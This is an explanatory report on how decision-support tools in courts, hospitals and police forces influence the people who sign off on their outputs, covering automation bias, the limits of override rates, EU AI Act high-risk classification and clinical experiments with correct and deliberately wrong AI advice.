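# Decision-support tools in courts, medicine and policing, and why human sign-off does not remove high-risk status

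## What these tools do and what a human signature means

Decision-support tools are software whose output informs a decision that a person formally makes. Courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals use them to read scans and rank patients by urgency, and police forces use them to assess how much danger a victim is in. The sign-off is the formal approval that the judge, doctor or officer gives, regardless of how much checking they did.

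Three simplified cases show the pattern.

A judge has to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The file contains the charge, the criminal record, both sides' arguments and a one-page report from a risk-assessment tool that rates the defendant's risk of reoffending as "high". The judge decides on detention and signs the order.

When a radiologist opens a mammogram, the software has already filled in a suggested category on the scale radiologists use to report how suspicious a finding looks. The radiologist studies the image, leaves the category unchanged and signs the report.

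A police officer takes a statement from a woman whose former partner has threatened her. The officer enters her answers into a form, and the software returns a risk level of "medium". The force's rules set protective measures for each level. The officer confirms the level and signs.

Legally, a person decided each of these cases. But no one can tell from the signatures whether the judge would have ordered detention without the extra page, or whether the radiologist would have chosen the same category on a blank form. How much a tool changes decisions is also a separate question from whether it improves them. A tool could determine nearly every outcome and improve most of them, or it could change only a few outcomes and do harm in those.

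### Ranking, risk flag, default

It helps to sort the output of these tools by what it leaves for the person to do.

Ranking cases determines which ones a person looks at first, or at all. A hospital can sort its queue of scans so that likely bleeds come to the top, and a police unit with time for only a few home visits can work down a list of households. The person still has full control over the cases they see, but no longer chooses which ones those are. If staff run out of time before the end of the list, the remaining cases get no human decision that anyone could overrule. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude scoring and ranking from the "narrow procedural" tasks, such as filing documents in fixed folders or spotting duplicates, because scoring and ranking are likely to have a broader effect on the assessment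 that follows.

A risk flag is a score, category or alert that marks a person or case as needing attention or caution, such as the judge's "high" band. The flag leaves the response to the judge, who can order detention, set bail conditions or do nothing, and can weigh the score against facts that the tool never received. People also draw conclusions from the absence of a flag. A nurse on a ward with an automatic sepsis alarm will tend to assume that a patient is stable if the alarm does not sound, which may be wrong.

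A default, such as the radiologist's pre-filled category, is a proposed decision that stands unless the person changes it, so doing nothing accepts it. The person can only veto the proposal, which usually takes more effort than agreeing because it requires a correction and perhaps a written reason instead of one click. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, a paper on the language of human oversight, distinguish automation that supplies information from automation that issues directives. One of the design questions they raise is whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for a positive instruction.

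These are ways of using a tool more than types of software, and the same number can be used in all of them. Suppose a tool calculates a probability of reoffending. The probability is a risk flag if the court prints it in the file, and a ranking if the probation service sorts its caseload by it. It is a default if a rule keeps everyone above a certain probability in custody unless the judge gives written reasons. The statistical model is the same in each case, so its accuracy figures do not show how much it leaves to the judge. The police officer's risk level is a mixed case. It appears on the screen as a flag, but the force's rules tie protective measures to it, so confirming the level is close to accepting a ready-made decision.

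### Presence, power and judgement

The usual reassurance about such tools is that there is a "human in the loop". Wilson and colleagues quote a typical definition, an approach that keeps "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level", and object that it is too vague to mean much in practice. They have a point, because the phrase combines three conditions that do not always occur together.

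The weakest form of human sign-off is presence, which means only that a person takes part in the procedure and signs the result. A clerk who sends out letters drafted by software is present in this sense, even if the clerk has no authority to change a word.

Power is the authority to overrule the tool and so change the outcome. The judge plainly has it. The police officer may have it on paper but much less in practice, if changing a level needs a supervisor's approval in the middle of a night shift. Power also depends on the form of the output. For example, a doctor who can change any report in the queue still has no power over a scan that is never shown in the queue.

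A person exercises judgement when they look at the case afresh, form a view from the evidence and could have reached a different conclusion. This requires time, skill and access to the evidence as well as the score. Skill can decline when people rely on these tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical study in which doctors became worse at finding tumours unaided after some months of working with AI support.

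A signature doesn't show whether the person who signed had the power to change the decision or exercised any judgement. Wilson and colleagues propose asking of any arrangement who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. These questions are more useful than asking whether a human is "in the loop".

Wilson and colleagues also explain why the loop metaphor misleads. It comes from control engineering, where sensors send readings to a controller, the controller sends instructions to a machine, and a human supervisor can watch and adjust the circuit. Decision systems do not routinely feed results back in this way. A judge who detains a defendant, for instance, does not find out whether that defendant would have offended if released, so an unnecessary detention never shows up as a mistake. *Humanwashing* is an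 argument and contains no measurements. Wilson and colleagues call for surveys and workplace observation to find out how often people override these systems or go along with them.

To measure a tool's influence on a decision, one would keep the defendant, the file and the judge the same and change only the tool's output from "high" to "low". If the decision would change, the tool determined it, whoever signed; otherwise, the tool made no difference in that case. Most tools presumably change some decisions and not others. A change does not by itself prove that the judge failed to judge, since someone who weighs a case carefully may properly give a reliable score some weight. The problem is when people give a score more weight than its reliability justifies.

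### Automation bias and the override rate

Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying on a tool's output more than its reliability warrants and discounting information that contradicts it. For example, a driver might trust the satnav over road signs in plain view. The bias produces two kinds of mistake.

A commission error is following a tool's wrong advice. A driver makes one by following a satnav's instruction to turn the wrong way into a one-way street. A radiologist would make one by signing off a tool's "benign" category for a tumour that is visible in the image.

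An omission error means missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a writer sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker underlined nothing. The police officer makes the same kind of mistake by overlooking a threat in the woman's statement because the form had no question about it and the tool gave the level as "medium".

Both mistakes also occur with conventional automation. Bengio and colleagues note that earlier research in aviation and monitoring tasks found people overlooking problems that automation failed to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. They report similar evidence for AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but add that the size and persistence of the effect appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one randomised experiment they cite, 2,784 participants worked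 on an annotation task with AI suggestions. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Labelling data is very different from sentencing or reading mammograms, so the result cannot give an error rate for courts or hospitals. It does suggest that the effort needed to disagree matters, and a default increases that effort.

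The override rate is the share of cases in which the person departs from the tool's output. A driver who takes a different road from the satnav's on 5 trips out of 50 has an override rate of 10%. This is the figure organisations most often have, and it is easy to collect, but people can easily misread it.

Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who overrides exactly those 100 removes every error. A reviewer who overrides 100 cases at random will, on average, correct 10 errors and introduce 90 new ones, raising the total from 100 to 180. Both reviewers have an override rate of 10%, so telling them apart requires knowing how often each overrides the tool when it is wrong and how often when it is right. That requires an independent way to establish the right answer. Radiology often has one, such as a biopsy or a later scan, but courts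 frequently do not.

A low override rate does not prove that a tool heavily influences decisions. A judge who agrees with the tool in 95 cases out of 100 might have made the same 95 decisions without it. Agreement is evidence of influence only when there is a comparison, either with similar cases decided without the tool or between people shown the same case with different outputs. When a tool ranks cases, the override rate also leaves out the cases that nobody opened.

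### What "high-risk" means in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview shows four levels, which are banned practices, high-risk systems, limited risk and minimal risk. A high-risk system is legal to sell and use if it meets certain duties. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises these as risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database. A system is high-risk if it falls under an annex of listed uses, which covers areas such as law enforcement and the administration of justice, or if it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The assessment must take place before the system goes on the market and depends on the system's purpose, so good and bad tools for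 predicting reoffending are in the same class. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses it. In the opening cases, the software companies would normally be the providers, and the court service, the hospital and the police force would be the deployers. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes the Commission's separate guidelines on transparency, which describe a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it. On that description, a judge who finds a score in the file is probably neither a provider nor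 a deployer, even though the judge signs the order.

The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that a deployer can take on a provider's obligations by putting its own name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying one, or by changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A police force that bought a general text-analysis program and used it to grade the danger to victims would have to consider whether that change of purpose gave it a provider's obligations.

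Adding human approval does not by itself take a listed system out of the high-risk class. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission explains that a system is listed because of its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents, and a human in the procedure does not change that purpose. A tool for predicting reoffending has the same purpose when a judge reads the prediction. The Commission adds that a provider cannot take a system out of the class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The rules already require human oversight of high-risk systems, so an exemption for supervised systems would release providers from the rules as soon as they met that one requirement.

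The words "by itself" matter because the Act exempts listed systems that do only limited tasks, and a provider may cite the human's role as part of the evidence that a task is limited. The word "listed" also matters, because a lack of human supervision does not add a tool to the list if its purpose is not already there. This reading is provisional, since the Commission's draft, published on 19 May 2026, is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had not adopted a final version as of 20 November 2026.

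Many policies assume that judges, doctors and officers notice when a tool's output is wrong and change the outcome. Whether they do is an empirical question. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. This finding is about performance and doesn't show how much the tools influenced people, but it is reason enough not to assume that a reviewer will catch the errors.

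The legal question is whether a tool's high-risk status depends on its purpose, the task it performs, or how much the human really decides. The answer need not match the evidence on how well people check these tools. A tool that predicts reoffending would stay on the EU's high-risk list even if judges were very good at correcting it. Officials could also approve every output of an unlisted program without scrutiny, and that would not make it high-risk.

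## How a tool can settle an outcome that a person signs

The question of whether one person can effectively supervise a machine's decisions predates the software now used in courts and hospitals. Most of the theory comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Its early cases were factories and cockpits, where a person monitors the instruments while automation does most of the work.

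### Origins in control rooms and cockpits

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates everything possible and leaves them the rest, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, explain that an irony in Bainbridge's sense is a solution that increases a problem instead of reducing it.

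Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A classic way to force attention was to make operators log the readings, but she remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a person can sign a computer-generated report without taking in what it says.

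Operators also cannot verify a computer's decisions as they happen if the plant installed it because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose answer should prevail when the two differ. Bainbridge concluded that the person monitoring the computer had "an impossible task".

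A judge who sees the word "high", without an explanation of how the software weighed the criminal record, is in a similar position to a plant operator, because the judge can only check whether "high" seems plausible for this defendant. The comparison is imperfect because a judge has more time and can read the case file.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested part of Bainbridge's argument in an experiment. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and responded when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right, so the correct answer was on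 the screen throughout.

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes the experiment. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). These misses are omission errors, and since both groups faced the same events, the difference is an effect of having the aid. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the published paper, gives the same percentages.

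Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it was right, but students who had it gave about two fewer correct responses on the unannounced events and about four fewer where its instructions were wrong. On those averages, one wrong instruction cancelled the benefit of roughly five correct prompts. The ratio would be different in a task that people do worse without help.

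The participants were students earning course credit, and nothing was at stake. Professionals can make the same errors, though. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, and afterwards said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. A professional's account of how they use a warning is therefore weak evidence of what they do when one appears.

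One explanation is that people share responsibility with the machine as they would with a colleague. In Skitka's report, students who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges. This is a correlation, so students who had relied on the aid may have described it that way afterwards. In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs made as many errors as people working alone, so a second signature may add less protection than it appears to.

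### From the output to the decision

The same tendencies can operate in courts, hospitals and police forces, along with others that depend on how the organisation uses the tool. The theory explains how each tendency could change an outcome, but how strong each one is in these settings has to be measured.

When staff have time to review only some cases, a tool that ranks them can settle the outcome for the rest. Suppose a police unit has 400 household files and time to open 20 of them this week. Software orders the files by estimated danger, and an officer reads the top 20, decides what to do about each and signs. Even if the officer is thorough and disagrees with the software on half of those files, the signature covers only those 20. The other 380 households got no human review because of where the software ranked them.

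Even without the software, the unit would have enough staff to read only 20 of the 400 files, but the ranking determines which households' files go unread. Suppose that 40 of the 400 households are in serious danger. An officer who picked 20 files at random would find two of the 40 on average. A good ranking might put 12 of them in the top 20, which is a large improvement, but the other 28 would go unread however carefully the officer studied those 20 files.

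A risk flag affects how a person judges the cases they do open. It can act as an anchor, psychologists' term for a number or label that pulls later estimates towards itself. A judge who would have put the chance of reoffending at 30% without the flag might put it at 45% after seeing "high" on the first page of the file. A missed appointment that would have looked like bad luck now looks like part of a pattern. Some of this shift may be justified, but an observer who sees only the final decision cannot tell how much.

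A flag can also deter people from disagreeing with it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents a formal model of this effect. A decision-maker chooses between a safe option and a risky one, using private information and an algorithm's yes-or-no recommendation. The recommendation changes the decision-maker's preferences as well as their beliefs, for instance because departing from it triggers an audit or a public backlash. The decision-maker then follows the recommendation more often than the information in it justifies. Under certain assumptions, the model implies that the algorithm should give a recommendation less often as the penalties for departing from it increase.

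An example with invented numbers shows how this could work in court. Suppose a judge considers releasing someone who then commits a new crime four times as bad as detaining anyone. Release and detention are equally bad when the probability of a crime is 25%, so the judge releases anyone below that threshold. Now suppose the judge also expects criticism if someone they released against a "high" flag commits a crime, and this makes that outcome five times as bad as detention. The threshold for flagged defendants falls to 20%. The judge would then detain a flagged defendant whose probability they put at 22%, but would have released the same person without the flag, even if they learned nothing from it.

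The example assumes that judges expect more blame for overruling a correct warning than for following a wrong one. There is a reason to expect this. If a judge releases someone despite a correct warning, there is a victim and a file that contains the warning, but if a judge detains someone because of a wrong warning, no one can observe that the person would have stayed out of trouble. If the mistake does come to light, the judge can point to the score. The balance depends on the institution, however, and a court whose detention orders often fail on appeal could push its judges towards release. The model establishes the direction of the effect under its assumptions, but how much blame real officials expect is an empirical question.

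A default can determine the outcome even when the person signing doesn't fear blame. A radiologist who hesitates between "probably benign" and "suspicious" may leave whichever category the software has filled in, because that takes less effort. The annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite is consistent with this explanation. Defaults probably matter little for obvious tumours and mainly affect borderline images, where a hospital most wants an expert's opinion.

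People tend to look less closely when a tool raises no flag. Human-factors researchers call this complacency, but it can begin as a sensible use of time. A nurse with eight patients and a fairly good sepsis alarm is right to go first to the patient whose alarm is sounding. It becomes a problem if the nurse also checks the others less carefully than before.

Suppose an alarm detects 90 of every 100 patients who deteriorate, and nurses without an alarm detect 80. If nurses with the alarm kept checking as carefully as before, and the patients it missed were no harder to spot, they would find 8 of the remaining 10, and the ward would detect 98. If they found only half of the remaining patients, the ward would detect 95, and if they relied on the alarm completely, 90. All three figures are better than 80, but a hospital that expected two independent checks to miss only 2 patients in 100 could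 be missing 10.

Workload makes this worse. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the reviewer time each one requires at the proper depth, and C is the time available. Suppose a court has 300 release decisions a week that need 20 minutes each, or 100 hours of work. If the judges have only 60 hours, either 120 cases get no proper review or every case gets 12 minutes instead of 20. If every case gets 12 minutes, all 300 orders carry the signature of a judge who looked at the file, and no one can see from them that the reviews were too short.

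Naito's inequality is mostly an accounting relation, and he describes it as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. He cites evidence from patent offices that quality falls when examiners have fewer hours per application: they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. He is mainly concerned with places where anyone can submit material and volume can grow quickly, such as patent offices and courts. He excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls the caseload and supervision may keep up with it.

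Targets put the same pressure on individual cases. If a court expects 12 minutes per decision, a judge who spends 40 minutes challenging one score has to take the extra time from other defendants. Proper checking can also mean doing the work twice. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Accepting the tool's output is the quickest way to save that time. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, which examines the evidence and reasoning. It cites repeated warnings in the literature that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough.

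These effects can combine. The police officer from the opening examples works from a ranked list, reads "medium" at the top of the form, and would need a supervisor's approval to change that level. Each influence may be mild by itself, but the officer could still confirm almost every level.

### What an override rate can hide

Most reviewers do better than overriding at random but don't catch every error. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no recommendations and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. If a reviewer corrects 20 of the 100 errors and wrongly overturns 18 correct recommendations, the reviewer has overridden the tool in 38 cases, or 3.8%, and the number of errors has fallen from 100 to 98.

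If a better tool makes only 38 errors in 1,000 cases and a reviewer overturns exactly those 38, the override rate is again 3.8%, but no errors remain. The override rate alone therefore cannot show whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping the tool's outputs or reviewing them well.

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong outputs than they overturn correct ones. A tool that is 90% accurate produces nine correct outputs for every wrong one, so the share of errors the reviewer catches must be more than nine times the share of correct outputs they overturn. The reviewer in the first example catches 20% of errors and overturns 2% of correct outputs, a ratio of ten, so the review reduces errors only slightly.

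If the court replaces the tool with one that is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer behaves as before, the reviewer will correct 2 of the new tool's 10 errors and overturn about 20 of its correct outputs. Review therefore raises the number of errors from 10 to about 28.

| Tool and reviewer | Tool's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
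|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate tool, weak reviewer | 100 | 20 | 18 | 3.8% | 98 |
| 96.2% accurate tool, perfect reviewer | 38 | 38 | 0 | 3.8% | 0 |
| 99% accurate tool, same weak reviewer | 10 | 2 | about 20 | about 2.2% | about 28 |

A real reviewer might become more cautious about overruling a tool with a better record. That would reduce the damage, but it would also leave fewer chances to catch the remaining errors. Naito makes the related point that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of them.

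A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because organisations usually learn about a tool's errors from the people who catch them. If reviewers who used to catch 80 of every 100 errors become tired or overloaded and catch only 20, the log falls from 80 errors to 20, and a manager could easily conclude that the supplier has improved the software. In Naito's notation, the number of errors an institution can observe is V × p × d, where p is the probability that an output contains an error and d is the probability that a reviewer detects it. The log shows only the product, so a drop in d looks the same as a drop in p.

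*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate is not necessarily evidence of desirable oversight, and recommends combining correction rates with qualitative reviews of cases. Its list of things to verify also includes how much time reviewers spend and why they reject outputs.

### Influence as a causal quantity

The test of influence is whether the decision on a case would change if only the tool's output changed. Applied to many cases, the test gives a number. For a tool with two possible outputs, let D(c, high) be the decision on case c when the tool shows "high", and D(c, low) the decision on that case when it shows "low". Influence is the share of cases in which the two differ. (The EU AI Act's "material influence" is a legal test and a separate matter.)

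A judge's override rate can be a very poor guide to how much a tool influences their decisions. A judge who never reads the score might still reach the decision it recommends in 96.2% of cases. Their override rate would be 3.8%, even though the tool had no influence. Another judge might distrust the tool so much that they always do the opposite of what it recommends. Their override rate would be 100%, but so would the tool's influence, because changing its output would change every decision.

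Nobody can decide the same case twice with a fresh mind, so researchers have to estimate a tool's influence by comparing groups. Suppose they give 200 judges the same case file, with a "high" risk rating for 100 judges chosen at random and a "low" rating for the rest. If 60 judges in the first group and 35 in the second order detention, the researchers would estimate that the "high" rating raised the detention rate by 25 percentage points compared with the "low" one.

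That 25-point difference in detention rates is the minimum share of judges whose decision depends on the output. The actual share could be higher, because judges who respond to the output in opposite ways cancel out in the averages. Suppose 30% would detain only if they saw "high", and 5% react against the software and would detain only if they saw "low". The difference would be 25 points, but the output would determine the decision for 35% of the judges.

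The result also depends on which outputs the researchers compare. Changing "high" to "low" is a bigger change than moving a score by one band, and neither shows what would happen if the court dropped the tool. To find that out, researchers would need some judges to see no score. Skitka and colleagues made this kind of comparison for missed events in their flight experiment. To test a default, researchers would change the category that the software fills in. To test a ranking, they would move a file from 15th place to 250th and see what happened to the household.

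None of these measurements shows whether the tool is good. A tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a sepsis alarm that never changed anyone's behaviour would be useless. An accurate tool that people use well may therefore have a great deal of influence. Suppose a tool changes 150 of 1,000 decisions, turning 110 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. Its influence is 15%, and it reduces errors by 70. If another tool changes only 20 of the 1,000 decisions, correcting 5 and making 15 wrong, its influence is 2%, but it adds 10 errors.

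When a tool strongly influences its human reviewers, an organisation can claim less for their review. If doctors accept every output, the hospital's decisions are exactly as accurate as the tool's. The hospital could defend this on the results if the tool is better than its doctors, but it could not also present the doctors as a safeguard against the tool's mistakes, because they would pass on all of them.

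Courts often have no independent way to establish the right answer, so an experiment may show that a score changed a quarter of the decisions but not whether the decisions became more accurate.

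## Experiments with clinicians given right and wrong advice

In medicine, researchers can often tell whether a tool's influence helps or harms. They collect scans with a confirmed diagnosis, or invent a patient with a particular disease, and then control the advice the software gives. In the full experiment, some clinicians judge a case with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. The difference between the first two groups' judgments measures the advice's influence, and comparing each group with the unaided one shows how much correct advice helps and wrong advice harms.

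For example, suppose 70% of doctors diagnose a patient correctly on their own, 80% do so with correct advice and 50% do so with wrong advice. The gap between the two advised groups is 30 percentage points, of which 10 are the benefit of correct advice and 20 are the harm of wrong advice. A researcher who left out the unaided group would find the same gap but could not tell how much of it was benefit and how much was harm.

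Most experiments with clinicians have a design limitation. Some have no unaided group. Others ask each clinician for an answer, show the advice and then allow a revision. This second design records an unaided answer for every case, but it also makes clinicians commit to a view before they see the advice. A radiologist who opens a report with the category already filled in has made no such commitment, so the second design may understate how much a pre-filled answer influences clinicians.

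### Wrong suggestions on scans

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on the usual scale of suspicion, and showed them the category that an AI system had supposedly suggested for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. If the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, the suggestion determined the category in at least 60% of cases for inexperienced radiologists and 37% for very experienced ones. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done alone.

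The AI system was a simulation, which limits what the figures mean. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, whereas a real tool's mistakes may occur mainly on images that people also find difficult, or on images that no radiologist would misread. The simulated error rate was also far higher than a hospital would knowingly accept. The inexperienced radiologists' average accuracy works out at about 62% with 12 wrong suggestions in 40, but would be about 78% with one in 40 if they behaved the same way.

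However, radiologists might follow a tool that rarely errs even more readily, because noticing several bad suggestions in an hour gives them reason to become suspicious. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing. The 19.8% figure is evidence of how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a reader, but it does not measure how often screening programmes make mistakes.

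In a randomised crossover experiment, where the same people work under both conditions, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians look for a ruptured knee ligament on MRI scans. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability law, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI assistance.

That percentage is a share of errors, though it is easy to misread as a share of scans. Suppose clinicians make 100 errors in 1,000 scans without a tool and 40 with one, and 18 of the 40 come from following wrong advice. Automation bias then accounts for 45% of the remaining errors, even though the tool has cut total errors by more than half. A hospital can use a high share to decide where to look for further improvement, but it is not evidence that the tool made diagnosis worse.

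### Flawed advice from language models

A chatbot can give fluent reasons for a diagnosis, unlike a tool that only suggests a category for a mammogram. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would catch mistakes in a chatbot's advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases (vignettes) and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references.

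Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the proposed next steps.

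Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with no inserted errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or roughly 28 points for the overall score and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. Reading the advice was also optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

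Since every participant had the same training, the trial cannot show whether the training helped, only that 20 hours of it did not make physicians immune. The trial also had no unaided group, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than from harm to the second. A follow-up trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, raised scores by 7.6 points by displaying accuracy cues beside the advice.

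*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short cases. Each case came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, which participants accepted or rejected. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and won or lost points.

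Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (half) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (about 16%). They therefore made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway.

In calculating the 50% acceptance rate for wrong advice, Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Leaving them out could raise the rate to at most 54%. They recruited participants through a commercial survey panel and did not verify their qualifications. More importantly, nobody diagnosed the cases unaided, so the acceptance rate does not distinguish nurses who accepted a plausible but wrong diagnosis because they relied too much on the software from those who did not know the answer.

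The same willingness to change one's mind is useful when the advice is good. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing chest discomfort. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they either read a prepared GPT-4 response or asked the model their own questions, and could then change their answer.

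Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white patient and from 63% to 80% for the Black patient. Much of the gain came from the first question, on what to do with the patient. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the correct option, full-dose aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Most, 62%, chose low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days.

No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. The experiment also used one patient and no deliberately wrong advice. But Goh and colleagues mention that when they repeated the case in May 2024, newer versions of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test. A physician who had already made that mistake would have had it confirmed, and anyone reviewing the record would have found no override to investigate.

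### When clinicians keep their own answer

Clinicians can also trust advice too little and reject it when it is correct. Five radiology societies call this algorithmic aversion in their 2024 joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. The clearest example among recent experiments comes from dermatology.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions. For each image, they set a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign", saw where a simulated AI system had placed its marker, and could then move the slider. The system was wrong on five of the images. The researchers told participants beforehand that it was about 80% accurate, but not which recommendations were wrong.

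When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the dermatologists rarely corrected themselves, switching to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). They kept a right answer despite wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Over all 5,352 cases, their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%. If they had adopted every recommendation, they would have been right 79% of the time.

The average effect was small because correct advice raised accuracy by 3 points while wrong advice lowered it by 7. It was still positive because there were 19 correct recommendations for every five wrong ones. With effects of the same size, the benefit would disappear if the system were wrong about 30% of the time.

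*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below baseline and correct advice made accurate decisions ten times more likely. If this is the study of dermatologists, the review is right about the harm, but the counts do not support a tenfold benefit, since correct advice raised accuracy from about 67% to about 70%.

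Both figures also depend on how Küper and colleagues set up the task. They counted sliders left near the middle of the scale as wrong, so the unaided score partly reflects caution. Each dermatologist also chose a position before seeing the system's marker, which probably made them less willing to change it, although the physicians in the chest-pain experiment answered first too and revised many of their answers. One difference is that GPT-4 gave those physicians a written answer, while the dermatologists saw only a marker on a scale.

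Giving doctors a good tool doesn't guarantee that their decisions will improve. An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with others who had only conventional resources. Sánchez gives the scores as 76% and 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%.

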